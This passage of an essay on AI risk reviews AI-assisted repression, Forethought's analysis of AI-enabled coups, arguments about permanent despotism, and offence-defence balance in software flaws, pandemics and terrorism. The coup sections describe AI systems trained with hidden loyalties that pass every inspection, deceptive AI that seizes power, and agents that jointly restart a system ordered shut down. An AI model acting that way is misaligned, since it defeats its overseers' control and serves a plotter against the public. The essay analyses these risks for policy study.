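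A government can also replace a model it loses access to. Anthropic banned the Malian consultant's account, but the finished platform runs on local models, so the ban did not affect it. Klein said other users had moved to open models when Anthropic's safeguards became too much trouble. Withholding Anthropic's strongest models from governments would not have prevented this work, which used weaker ones.

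AI's mistakes also matter less to a government than to a terrorist. One bad step can ruin a bomb plot, but a surveillance system that misses half of all dissidents still finds the other half, and many of those it misses may keep quiet because they don't know they were missed. The government can correct the system and try again the next day. When the system leads to false accusations, the people accused suffer most of the harm.

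Unlike a terrorist attack, repression may also involve no single event that alerts the outside world. A population can lose its liberty through thousands of refused tickets, deleted posts and police visits. Governments can use the same system to catch ordinary criminals, which makes it harder to tell when policing becomes repression.

### Exiles, customers and armed groups

Authoritarian governments can use AI against critics who have left the country. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who used ChatGPT to edit reports on "cyber special operations" against critics at home and abroad. The reports described a fake obituary for one exiled dissident and operators who posed as American immigration officials to threaten another. According to the reports, 300 people worked on such operations in one province, and other places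 had similar teams. The teams reportedly used Chinese open-weight models for monitoring, profiling and translation, but the campaign still needed a lot of labour.

Much of this failed as public propaganda. The user reported that one unit made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, got more than 300 shares or comments. But a threat can work even if only its target reads it. The user claimed that some dissidents had become less active or given up. OpenAI could not confirm all the claims, but it found online activity that closely matched several of them.

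AI can also help a government run operations abroad in languages its agents don't speak. Another user, who Anthropic thinks may have been a contractor for Chinese state security, spoke no Arabic but spent several days trying to recruit people in Syria to inform on Uyghur fighters. Claude drafted messages in the local dialect and translated the replies. The user also looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang. Those relatives could be used to threaten recruits only if China's domestic security services cooperated.

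Governments can buy surveillance systems that they can't build themselves. China is the world's largest exporter of AI surveillance technology, according to Ryan and colleagues, and repression at home seems to help its companies sell abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that a company's first security contract from a prefecture with recent unrest made it three times as likely to start exporting. Two years later, the company had also produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%.

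Companies elsewhere sell surveillance tools too. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account used to build a platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, and found no sign that the platform had gone beyond a pilot. The Malian platform shows that a government may not need a specialist supplier, which makes controls on the sale of finished products less useful.

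There is much less evidence that governments use AI to help armed groups. Anthropic found a cell in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and was also working on a ballistic missile with a planned range of over 2,000 kilometres. A test rocket apparently failed. The company names no state sponsor, so the case is not evidence that a government helped the group.

AI may make it easier for governments to spread propaganda for one side in a war. Anthropic linked one influence operation to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. Its operator used Claude to write testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. Anthropic could not confirm that anyone delivered it.

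### Whether AI would mislead the ruler

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that AI could leave a dictator badly misinformed. Democratic governments learn that their policies are failing from elections, a free press and open protest. A ruler who suppresses these needs another source of information, and machine learning seems to offer a way to measure public opinion without them. But the system learns from censored media and from people who are afraid to speak. It may repeat the regime's own beliefs with false precision, and officials who act on those beliefs produce more data of the same kind.

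A simple calculation shows the problem. If *d* is the share of people who oppose the ruler and *s* is the share of opponents who say so, then

Visible opposition = *d* × *s*

Suppose 40% of people oppose the ruler and 5% of them admit it, so visible opposition is 2%. A crackdown then raises real opposition to 50% but cuts the share who admit it to 1%. Visible opposition falls to 0.5%, and the ruler concludes that the crackdown worked. Reading more messages doesn't help, because visible opposition would also be 0.5% if only 1% of people opposed the ruler and half of them said so.

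Better models might get around this by inferring what people hide. If a model could estimate *s*, perhaps by comparing what the same people write in public and in private, it could work out *d*. It could also use behaviour, as Mali's platform does when it flags people who use encryption and tries to infer secret meetings from phone data. Stronger models are probably also better at recognising irony and coded language.

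None of the published cases shows that such inferences are accurate. People use encryption for many reasons, and those who learn that the government reads their private messages will censor what they write there too. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* notes that Iranian agencies have used software to estimate public attitudes, but their use of it doesn't show whether it gave any warning of the protests in January.

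Better models also can't help a ruler whose officials don't want the truth. One Chinese contractor had Claude put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations" in briefings for officials. Chinese developers face a similar problem when they choose training data. A 2025 national standard that Ryan and colleagues describe requires them to exclude any source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal or undesirable".

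How much a model's censorship limits the ruler depends on where it is applied. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, names three possibilities: the original training data, later training, and filters on the model's answers. A government could easily remove the filters from its own copy. Restoring facts the model never learned would take more work, and an official would have to be willing to ask for it.

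The objection is strongest against claims that AI can measure public opinion or forecast unrest. It is much weaker against identification, since a camera system can match a face to a name whatever the person thinks. A ruler could therefore be quite wrong about how many people are discontented and still be very good at finding those who speak out. A misinformed ruler may also be no less dangerous, because false confidence could lead to a war, or to a massacre when an uprising comes as a surprise.

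Researchers could test the two views by comparing a government's AI estimates with an anonymous measure of opinion. In a list experiment, for example, half the respondents see four harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus "I oppose the president". If the averages are 2.1 and 2.5, about 40% oppose the president, though no individual has admitted it. Farrell and colleagues would expect the AI estimates to diverge from this figure after a crackdown. If better models kept the gap small, the reply would be right.

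Few despots would allow such a survey, and fewer would publish their own estimates. The records of a fallen government may be more useful, because they could show what its systems predicted, what officials told the ruler and what people did next. Bangladesh might have such records if Hasina's security agencies used AI in this way and kept the files.

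## Using AI to seize power and to hold it permanently

An elected leader, a general or the head of an AI company could also become a despot by having AI do work that earlier plotters needed many people to do. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research institute Forethought published in April 2025. They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. No country has an army of such robots yet.

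### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, officers use troops to remove the government. In an executive coup, a leader who took office lawfully removes the limits on that office one by one, for example by filling the courts and the legislature with supporters. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that many observers considered authoritarian by 2020.

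A military coup can succeed with only a small part of the army. Davidson relies here on Naunihal Singh, who argues in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they side with whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and a few important buildings and announce that the army supports them. If nobody contradicts them, other soldiers may believe the announcement and fall in line. The rest of the army may dislike the new ruler, but no unit knows whether the others feel the same way, and it is dangerous to be the first to object.

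The plotters still need some soldiers to start the coup, and they need the country to keep working afterwards. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave up power because so many parts of society were unhappy with it. Even starting a coup is hard in an established democracy, since soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be too. For a handful of people to succeed, AI would have to do the fighting and then replace any officials and workers who refused to cooperate.

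### A coup in five steps

Forethought identifies three developments that would make it possible to seize power using AI. A leader could replace staff with AI workers that obey only that leader. The head of an AI company could give models a hidden loyalty, which those models would pass on to later ones. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design while everyone else had weaker ones.

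These developments also make one another easier. A chief executive with AI systems that do research and obey every order can have them build hidden loyalties into other AI systems without any employee knowing. A president with sole access to the best AI adviser can ask it how to get loyal AI systems into the army.

One of the report's invented scenarios combines all three. In 2030 the US government brings all leading AI development into a single project under a scientist named Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that obey only him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he has these systems make every future model secretly loyal to him too. The armed forces then install the models in drones, tanks and communication networks. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves sends combat robots to surround the White House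 and takes over as head of state.

| Step | What the AI has to do | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| One project takes over all leading AI development | Nothing yet | Legislators who insist on several projects |
| AI replaces the human researchers | Design new models without human help | Rules that keep separate human teams in charge of each stage |
| Each new model gets a hidden loyalty | Pass every inspection | Outside auditors, rival models and records of the training |
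| The armed forces install the models | Keep the loyalty working in many kinds of equipment | Several suppliers and independent review of designs |
| Robots seize the capital | Act together before anyone responds | Off-switches, forces under other commanders and public refusal |

Centralising AI development in a single project does the most to make the other steps possible. It leaves no rival company whose models could check for hidden loyalties, and nobody outside the project may know enough to inspect its work. Forethought therefore advises governments not to centralise AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Davidson told AXRP that a very well-designed central project might be safer than the present arrangement, because companies now face so few constraints. Regulating several projects would probably be even safer.

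Tests that nobody has invented yet could also expose a hidden loyalty. Davidson points out that someone might examine a stored copy of the model five years later. A model that can deceive every inspector might also be deceiving the plotter. Davidson thinks a company could check for this with internal tests that it had not taught the model to pass. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, was less convinced and argued that even a 5% chance of hastening an AI takeover should put off the head of an AI company, who presumably has a comfortable life already.

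Controlling the army would be harder than in the story. Davidson expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to run different kinds of equipment, so a loyalty hidden in the model that designed them would have to spread to many of them and still work. Military reviewers, who already look for foreign sabotage, might notice it.

However, the plotter may not need most of the army. Davidson suggests that a coup could succeed if 10% of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% did nothing. Coup plotters have long relied on most of the army doing nothing. A military AI system designed to do nothing when it can't tell which orders are lawful could therefore help a plotter, even though engineers might consider that design safe.

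Off-switches have a similar weakness. Forethought recommends a hard-coded switch that lets people shut down autonomous weapons remotely, and Davidson suggests having one company's AI control a robot while another company's AI can turn it off. Either arrangement could stop a disloyal robot, but a plotter who got control of the switches could turn off the loyal 90%. Shutting down a large part of the army should therefore also require approval from several people.

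### A head of state who needs no secrecy

A president could openly demand loyal military AI. In the simplest scenario Davidson described to AXRP, tension with China leads the United States to automate its forces quickly, and the president insists that military AI obey the commander-in-chief. Critics object that this would make a coup possible, but the president has enough support to push the order through. Once the robots are in service, the president can ignore the courts and clear protesters from the streets without needing soldiers to cooperate. The plan requires neither a brilliant AI strategist nor a hidden loyalty that an auditor might find.

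The law might not prevent this. The US Constitution was written without robot armies in mind. Davidson thinks it was clearly meant to limit a president's control over the military, but isn't confident that its wording rules out a robot army that obeys the president.

Courts and legislators have the most influence before military robots enter service, when they can withhold money or demand a different design. They are much weaker afterwards, because court rulings depend on officials, police and soldiers to carry them out. Forethought proposes two designs that would keep more people involved. Junior officers could each command a small group of weapons, so that a general could use a large force only through them. Or orders to a large force could require approval from several people, with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Both designs would slow an army down, so commanders would probably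 ask for exceptions in case of a surprise attack. A plotter could then use an exception by claiming that an attack was under way.

Dividing authority among AI systems isn't enough by itself. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) describes a small model, worked through by hand, in which agents that each stayed within their permissions could together restart a system that civilian authorities had lawfully ordered to stop.

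### Loyalty to the law

Forethought's most general recommended safeguard is to train AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, whoever asks. In AI systems that work as soldiers or officials, this training would partly replace the human conscience that used to make coups harder to carry out.

In a constitutional crisis, the two sides usually disagree about what the law is. If AI systems follow what a rule's drafters meant, the drafters gain power, because they might claim intentions that nobody else can find in the text. If the systems obey a court, the judges could stage a coup themselves. If the systems rely on their own reading of the law, someone may find a loophole. Davidson suggested on the podcast AXRP that AI could predict how the Supreme Court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. That would stop judges from simply seizing power, but whoever trains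 the AI would still have to decide what good faith means.

An AI's obedience to the law also does little to prevent an executive coup in which the leader changes the law first. In a dictatorship, it could make matters worse, because the law may require officials to report dissidents.

Filan also worried that AI might make countries too stable. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain. If a region tried to leave a country illegally today, the outcome would depend partly on what many people were willing to do. Once a government has automated its army, the outcome may depend on how engineers trained the machines years earlier. Davidson agreed that this was a real drawback and had no settled answer to it.

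### How likely an AI-enabled coup is

Davidson told AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". The show notes to another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give the same figure for AI-enabled coups over the next 30 years.

Davidson made the estimate by thinking through the steps a coup would require. Davidson considers some of them fairly likely, such as a few companies developing superhuman AI and their leaders wanting more influence. Two others are less likely than not, namely that someone decides to do something outrageous and that the plan works. Davidson tried 40% for each of these two, which gives a 16% chance of both. If the earlier steps have a combined chance of 60%, which is an invented figure, the total is 9.6%. Lowering the two uncertain steps to 20% each would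 reduce it to 2.4%. Davidson also noted that a coup could come from either a company or a head of state, so the total might need to be higher.

Nobody has data that would settle which of these numbers is better. *Seizing Power* and similar research can show how people behave in coups, but the disputed steps depend on AI systems that don't exist yet. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on routes to AI-based totalitarian rule, describes AI-enabled coups as a convincing but newly formulated threat that has received little empirical study.

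Davidson is more worried about autocracies such as China and Russia, because their leaders have fewer checks on their power left to remove. AI would mainly make existing rule in those countries harder to end. Davidson also considers AI-enabled coups more dangerous than AI-assisted biological terrorism, because far more people want power than want mass death, and some of those who want power will already control the strongest AI.

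### The argument that a despotism could last forever

A coup is a much greater disaster if nobody can ever reverse it. The argument that AI could make despotism permanent has three premises:

1. Despotisms have ended because the population revolted, the ruler's supporters changed sides, the ruler died and the successor was weaker or less committed, or a foreign enemy won.
2. Advanced AI could remove each of these causes.
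3. No other cause would take their place.

If all three are true, an AI-backed despotism could last indefinitely. But AI would have to remove all four causes of collapse almost completely. Suppose each cause gives the regime a 1% chance of falling per year, for a total of about 4%. If AI removed three of them entirely, the chance would still be 1% a year.

| Chance of collapse each year | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
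|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | Practically none |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

AI could easily turn a despotism that would have lasted 25 years into one that lasts a century, which would be terrible for the people living under it. Making it last a thousand years is far harder, because even a single remaining threat with a 1% chance of ending the regime each year would almost certainly end it before then.

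### Revolt and defection

AI could plausibly make revolt much harder. Surveillance can find organisers early, robots don't hesitate to fire on crowds, and strikes lose their force if AI can do the strikers' work. Forethought adds that a new ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped in the coup with AI, leaving no general or minister who could change sides.

But replacing all these people would take time. Until machines can do every essential job, the ruler needs engineers, officers and power-station staff, and many of them will realise that they are going to be replaced. A general who expects to lose all influence in two years has a strong reason to act against the ruler this year. Despite all their surveillance, Iran's rulers still needed men willing to shoot when they put down the uprising of January 2026.

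### Succession, faults and changing aims

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession is the main weakness of totalitarian rule. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, but their successors relaxed the terror. In a passage from the chapter on Econlib (2005), Caplan argues that a totalitarian state competing with freer countries has to let its future leaders learn about them or fall dangerously behind, but what they learn may weaken their belief in the system. He therefore thinks the most dangerous technologies are those that help solve the problem of succession.

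AI might make a human successor unnecessary. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people can do, would make it possible to record a ruler's goals in great detail and preserve the record without errors. AI systems could then run a state according to those goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They claim only that this is technically feasible, not that it is likely.

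The part about preserving the record is convincing. Suppose a state keeps three copies of its instructions, each copy has a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a given year, and every year the state repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The record is lost only if at least two copies fail in the same year. With *p* as the chance that one copy fails, that probability is

3*p*² − 2*p*³ ≈ 0.000003

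or about 0.3% over a thousand years. Five copies would make it about 300 times smaller. But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. If all of them contain the same mistake, comparing them will not reveal it.

Faults in the AI are therefore a greater threat than lost data. A ruler may believe that the machines share the ruler's aims when they have only learned to appear loyal. The ruler's despotism would then end, though people might live under the AI instead. Forethought similarly argues that coups relying on deceptive AI might succeed temporarily, until the AI systems took power for themselves. A shared weakness could also let a hacker disable the whole security apparatus at once.

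The regime's aims might also change even if every copy of its instructions stayed intact. A command such as "protect the nation" doesn't specify what to do if half the population moves to another planet or wants to merge with a neighbouring state. Somebody or something has to interpret it, and each interpretation may move a little further from what the ruler meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that the state could store original versions of its AI systems and consult them when the meaning was in doubt. That would probably slow the drift a good deal, but it might also leave the state unable to cope with situations that the originals can't interpret correctly, which would make it more likely to fall.

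### Foreign rivals and imported chips

Foreign countries can threaten a despotism by defeating it in war or by being visibly better places to live. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* summarises Caplan's view that comparison with freer states weakens totalitarian regimes and that a single world regime would remove this check.

Caplan's estimates are guesses, but they depend heavily on how many independent countries remain. On Econlib (2008), he quotes his chapter's figure of 5% for the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. Elsewhere in the chapter, he lowers the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raises it to 25% if only one is left.

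*AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, has a similar condition. It argues that an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself. A coup in a single country would not meet that condition unless the country went on to dominate the others. Forethought thinks this could happen if AI progress becomes very fast and the coup is in the leading country. Davidson expects a dictator to be more willing than a democracy to use such a lead to dominate other countries, because a democracy contains powerful groups that favour trade and alliances.

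A despotism that runs on AI also needs a steady supply of chips, and most countries import the advanced ones. If a tenth of a regime's working chips failed each year and foreign suppliers refused to replace them, 35% would still work after ten years and 12% after twenty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the essential parts of chip production across democratic countries to prevent an extreme concentration of power. A coup in one country would then not give the new ruler control of the whole supply.

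A regime could prepare for a chip boycott by stockpiling chips, making cruder ones itself or running more efficient models. Surveillance needs relatively few chips, so a boycott might also weaken a regime's ability to keep up with rivals more than its control of the population. Dependence on chips is therefore a better reason to doubt that a despotism could last a thousand years than to doubt that it could last thirty.

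### Whether concentrated power proves permanence

Even if one person could gain complete control, that control might not be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that people have permanently lost their power over the future only when there is no realistic way to restore it. Each step towards that point needs its own evidence. A ruler may command every soldier today and still depend on foreign chips, ageing power stations, or AI systems that nobody fully understands.

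The third premise, that no new cause of collapse would appear, is the hardest to defend, because it covers causes that nobody has thought of. Past rulers could not have listed everything that would eventually end their regimes. Defenders of the argument can reply that AI would be much better than any earlier government at detecting new dangers. That may be true, but the regime would still have to avoid serious mistakes for a thousand years.

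Some proponents of the argument share these doubts. Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, published on Cold Takes, he names lock-in as one of the weakest points of that case and calls the original discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism at below 1%. Davidson's 10% is for a coup, not permanent rule, so the two estimates don't contradict each other. If one AI-enabled coup in ten led to permanent rule, for example, a 10% chance of a coup would mean a 1% chance of permanent rule. Caplan's 5% is higher partly because it covers a world government that appears at any time within a thousand years.

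In Econlib's extract, Caplan also warns that people who fear other catastrophes could prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considers the greater threat. To prevent engineered pandemics or dangerous AI, they may call for a single authority with power over every country.

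## Whether defences can keep pace

Whether the world needs anything as drastic as a single global authority depends on how well ordinary defences work. The fifth premise of the argument for worry is that these defences will not keep the harm small. But AI also helps the people who repair software, design vaccines and track down terrorists, so the outcome depends largely on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it, and how soon.

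### Why the balance can change direction

The offence-defence balance is the cost of an attack compared with the cost of preventing or absorbing it. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows that the balance for a given technology can reverse when both sides do more of what they were already doing.

One of their examples is the search for unknown flaws in software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defenders find *D*, and neither search affects the other. If the defenders fix everything they find, the average number of flaws left for the attacker to use is

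Usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The table shows what happens in a program with ten flaws as better tools help both sides equally.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if defenders fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

In the middle column, better tools first help the attacker, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Once each side finds more than half of the flaws, further progress helps the defenders, because they miss fewer and fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a larger army can eventually cover the whole border. They don't expect it everywhere. For example, a warship under missile attack may never be able to launch enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in one another's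 way. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens and most forms of terrorism to later work.

The right-hand column accounts for flaws that defenders find but don't fix, which the model leaves out. If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, the turning point disappears and every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search.

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that AI will change the balance between attack and defence much, since earlier technologies rarely did. One piece of evidence in that debate is that the rate of deaths in conflict has no obvious long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. For example, a country with no hope of resisting may surrender at once, so few people could die even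 when attackers have a huge advantage. Most of the historical evidence also concerns states, which can deter one another by threatening retaliation, but such threats would do little to deter someone who wants everyone dead.

### Software flaws and the people who fix them

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 150 more organisations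 were to get access from June.

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of tests, mostly of exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, serious flaws recorded in May were 262% above the 2025 baseline, but Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, so people may have searched harder. Only one of the model's five reports to the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, described a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improved on them mainly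 by producing fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denies that it finds flaws any better than other models and objects that Anthropic asks for trust instead of publishing details. The company says that publishing them before owners have installed the fixes would put users at risk.

Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone repairs it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in a month, and that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and fix them. Some maintainers of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, asked the company to slow down. Anthropic's dashboard for such software (2026) shows that by 2 November the company's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. The company had reported 5,087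 of them to maintainers and knew of fixes for 629 of those reported, or 12%.

The security company VulnCheck gives a lower count in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), having found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed public ledger. KIberblick, in *Glasswing* (2026), accepts part of VulnCheck's criticism but thinks another part misreads Anthropic's figures. It adds that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly repair in their own products. By either count, many more flaws have been found than fixed.

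VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks, but little evidence of what will happen now that more people have similar tools. About 1,650 of Anthropic's findings were duplicates, which VulnCheck treats as a sign of failure. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, overlap between searches helps defenders, because the flaws they find are then more likely to be the ones an attacker would have found, though the advantage depends on fixing them in time.

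Companies can repair their own code much faster than volunteers can. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Business customers used a weaker public model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. But commercial products usually contain open-source code, so even a bank with an excellent security team may have to wait for a volunteer to fix a flaw in that code.

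Early access gave defenders about seven months before the public could download a model with comparable hacking ability. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, recorded 421 known fixes on the dashboard in early September, so the total had been growing by about 100 a month. At that rate, clearing the 4,458 reported flaws without a known fix would take more than three and a half years. The backlog is probably less alarming than this suggests, because maintainers fix some flaws without announcing it and consider many of them minor. Of the flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

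For much open-source software, then, the head start was too short. A finished repair still has to be installed on the computers that need it, and until then it can help attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. As models get better at writing exploits, owners have less time to install the update. It is still unclear how well such models can attack a well-run network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found significant improvement in multi-step simulated attacks, but Tom Quinn of the technology site Digit reports that the institute could not say whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

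The longer-term outlook is better, at least in principle, because developers can search their code and remove flaws before release, so that attackers never see them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but also cites research showing that AI-written repairs can introduce new ones. Defenders will gain the advantage only if they remove flaws faster than people and AI create them.

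### The speed of an epidemic

A software company can update a million computers overnight, but a vaccine has to pass trials, be manufactured and reach people while the disease spreads. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain and the United States didn't authorise their first COVID-19 vaccines until December. AI may speed up vaccine design, but that was already the fastest step.

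The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants the world to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Even this might be too slow on its own. If an outbreak has 100 cases when doctors recognise it and the number doubles every five days, then after 100 days there will have been 20 doublings:

100 × 2²⁰ ≈ 105 million cases

Recognising the outbreak 20 days sooner would mean four fewer doublings, so there would be about 6.6 million cases when the vaccine was ready. If masks, testing and isolation stretched the doubling time from five days to 20, there would be only 3,200 cases. Earlier detection and simple measures that slow the spread can therefore matter more than a faster vaccine, and they make the vaccine more useful when it comes.

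Screening DNA orders could stop an attack before it starts. Many companies that make DNA compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. This could keep one step of a biological attack hard even if an AI made the others easy. But in many places screening is voluntary, and an attacker may need only one careless supplier. The screening software also has to improve as AI does. In October 2025, researchers at Microsoft and other organisations reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins could evade the software. After an update, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. So defenders can repair screening, though in biology the 3% that the software missed could matter a great deal.

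Better ventilation, stocks of good masks and routine sewage testing protect against many pathogens, including ones that nobody has identified. These measures come closest to a complete defence against biological threats. AI can't do much of this work, which mostly takes money, equipment and building. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, suggest in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* a national network for rapid countermeasures against biological and chemical agents, but point out that governments have been very reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never arrive. They conclude that nobody yet has a satisfactory answer to dangerous abilities becoming available to almost everyone.

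### Searching for terrorists

Police and intelligence agencies can use AI to read posts, connect scattered records, and look for unusual purchases, journeys and payments. The CSIS brief on the future of terrorism describes systems that transcribe a phone call, translate it and give it a threat score. Terrorists often reveal information online by accident, and agencies don't have enough analysts to read it all, so these systems could be a real help.

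As with predicting protests, even a good system will mostly flag innocent people, though combining several kinds of record can reduce false alarms. In a hypothetical country of 50 million adults, 100 are planning an attack. Each kind of record flags 90% of the plotters and 1% of everyone else, and its errors are independent of those in the other kinds.

| Records that must all raise an alarm | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged |
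|---|---|---|
| Messages | 90 | 500,000 |
| Messages and payments | 81 | 5,000 |
| Messages, payments and travel | 73 | 50 |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that the three alarms make independent mistakes, which is seldom true. Someone who often writes to relatives in a war zone, sends them money and flies out to see them could set off all three. Combining the alarms also requires the government to link the messages, payments and journeys of all 50 million people. A ruler could use the same database to find protest organisers by changing the description of the person to look for. The CSIS brief warns that surveillance built for counterterrorism could grow into political monitoring, and that officials may trust a computer's score even when the evidence behind it is weak.

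Investigators can avoid some of this by starting from a tip or a seized phone and following the suspect's contacts. That takes far less information about everybody else. But it may miss a lone attacker whom nobody has reported, and AI might help more people plan alone.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has asked what would happen if some technology defeated every defence of this kind. His *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) proposes that, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

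- States have a limited ability to prevent crime within their borders.
- The world has a limited ability to solve global problems that require countries to cooperate.
- People have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade.

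Bostrom's best-known illustration of the vulnerable world hypothesis is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons require material that is scarce and hard to produce, which was luck, since nobody knew beforehand that physics would turn out that way. Bostrom imagines instead that anyone could release the energy of the atom with metal, glass and an electric current. If one person in a million would use such a weapon, that is 8,000 people in a world of eight billion, and no city would be safe for long. AI could matter either by being such a weapon or by helping people to discover one sooner. Bostrom doesn't claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

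One reply is that the example simply assumes there is no defence. In reality, people also invent protections, so a weapon would have to be cheap, devastating and very hard to defend against to end civilisation. Guns and explosives have been widely available for more than a century without doing so. This is a good argument against expecting any particular technology to end civilisation. It is a weaker argument against the hypothesis itself, which is only that some technology will do so "at some point". If each major technology had just a 1% chance of ending civilisation, the chance that at least one in a hundred would do so is 63%. Defenders of the reply can answer that each new protection should lower the risk from later technologies, so the 1% wouldn't stay constant.

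A second reply is that the remedy could itself enable tyranny. To leave the default condition, states would need extremely effective policing. Bostrom describes a version in which everyone wears a device that records them continuously, and officers watch for signs of danger. With 8,000 potential attackers, even a system that stopped 99.9% of them would let eight through. The policing would therefore have to be almost perfect, which would also make it an almost ideal tool for a despot, a danger Bostrom acknowledges. If easy nukes existed, many people might accept the risk of tyranny to survive. But until someone finds such a weapon, they would be accepting that risk to prevent a catastrophe that may never be possible.

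Controls can also apply to materials instead of people. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons largely by guarding uranium and plutonium, without having to watch everyone who understands physics. This works as long as a weapon needs something scarce, which may be true of many biological weapons but not of a hacking program.

### AI as a normal technology

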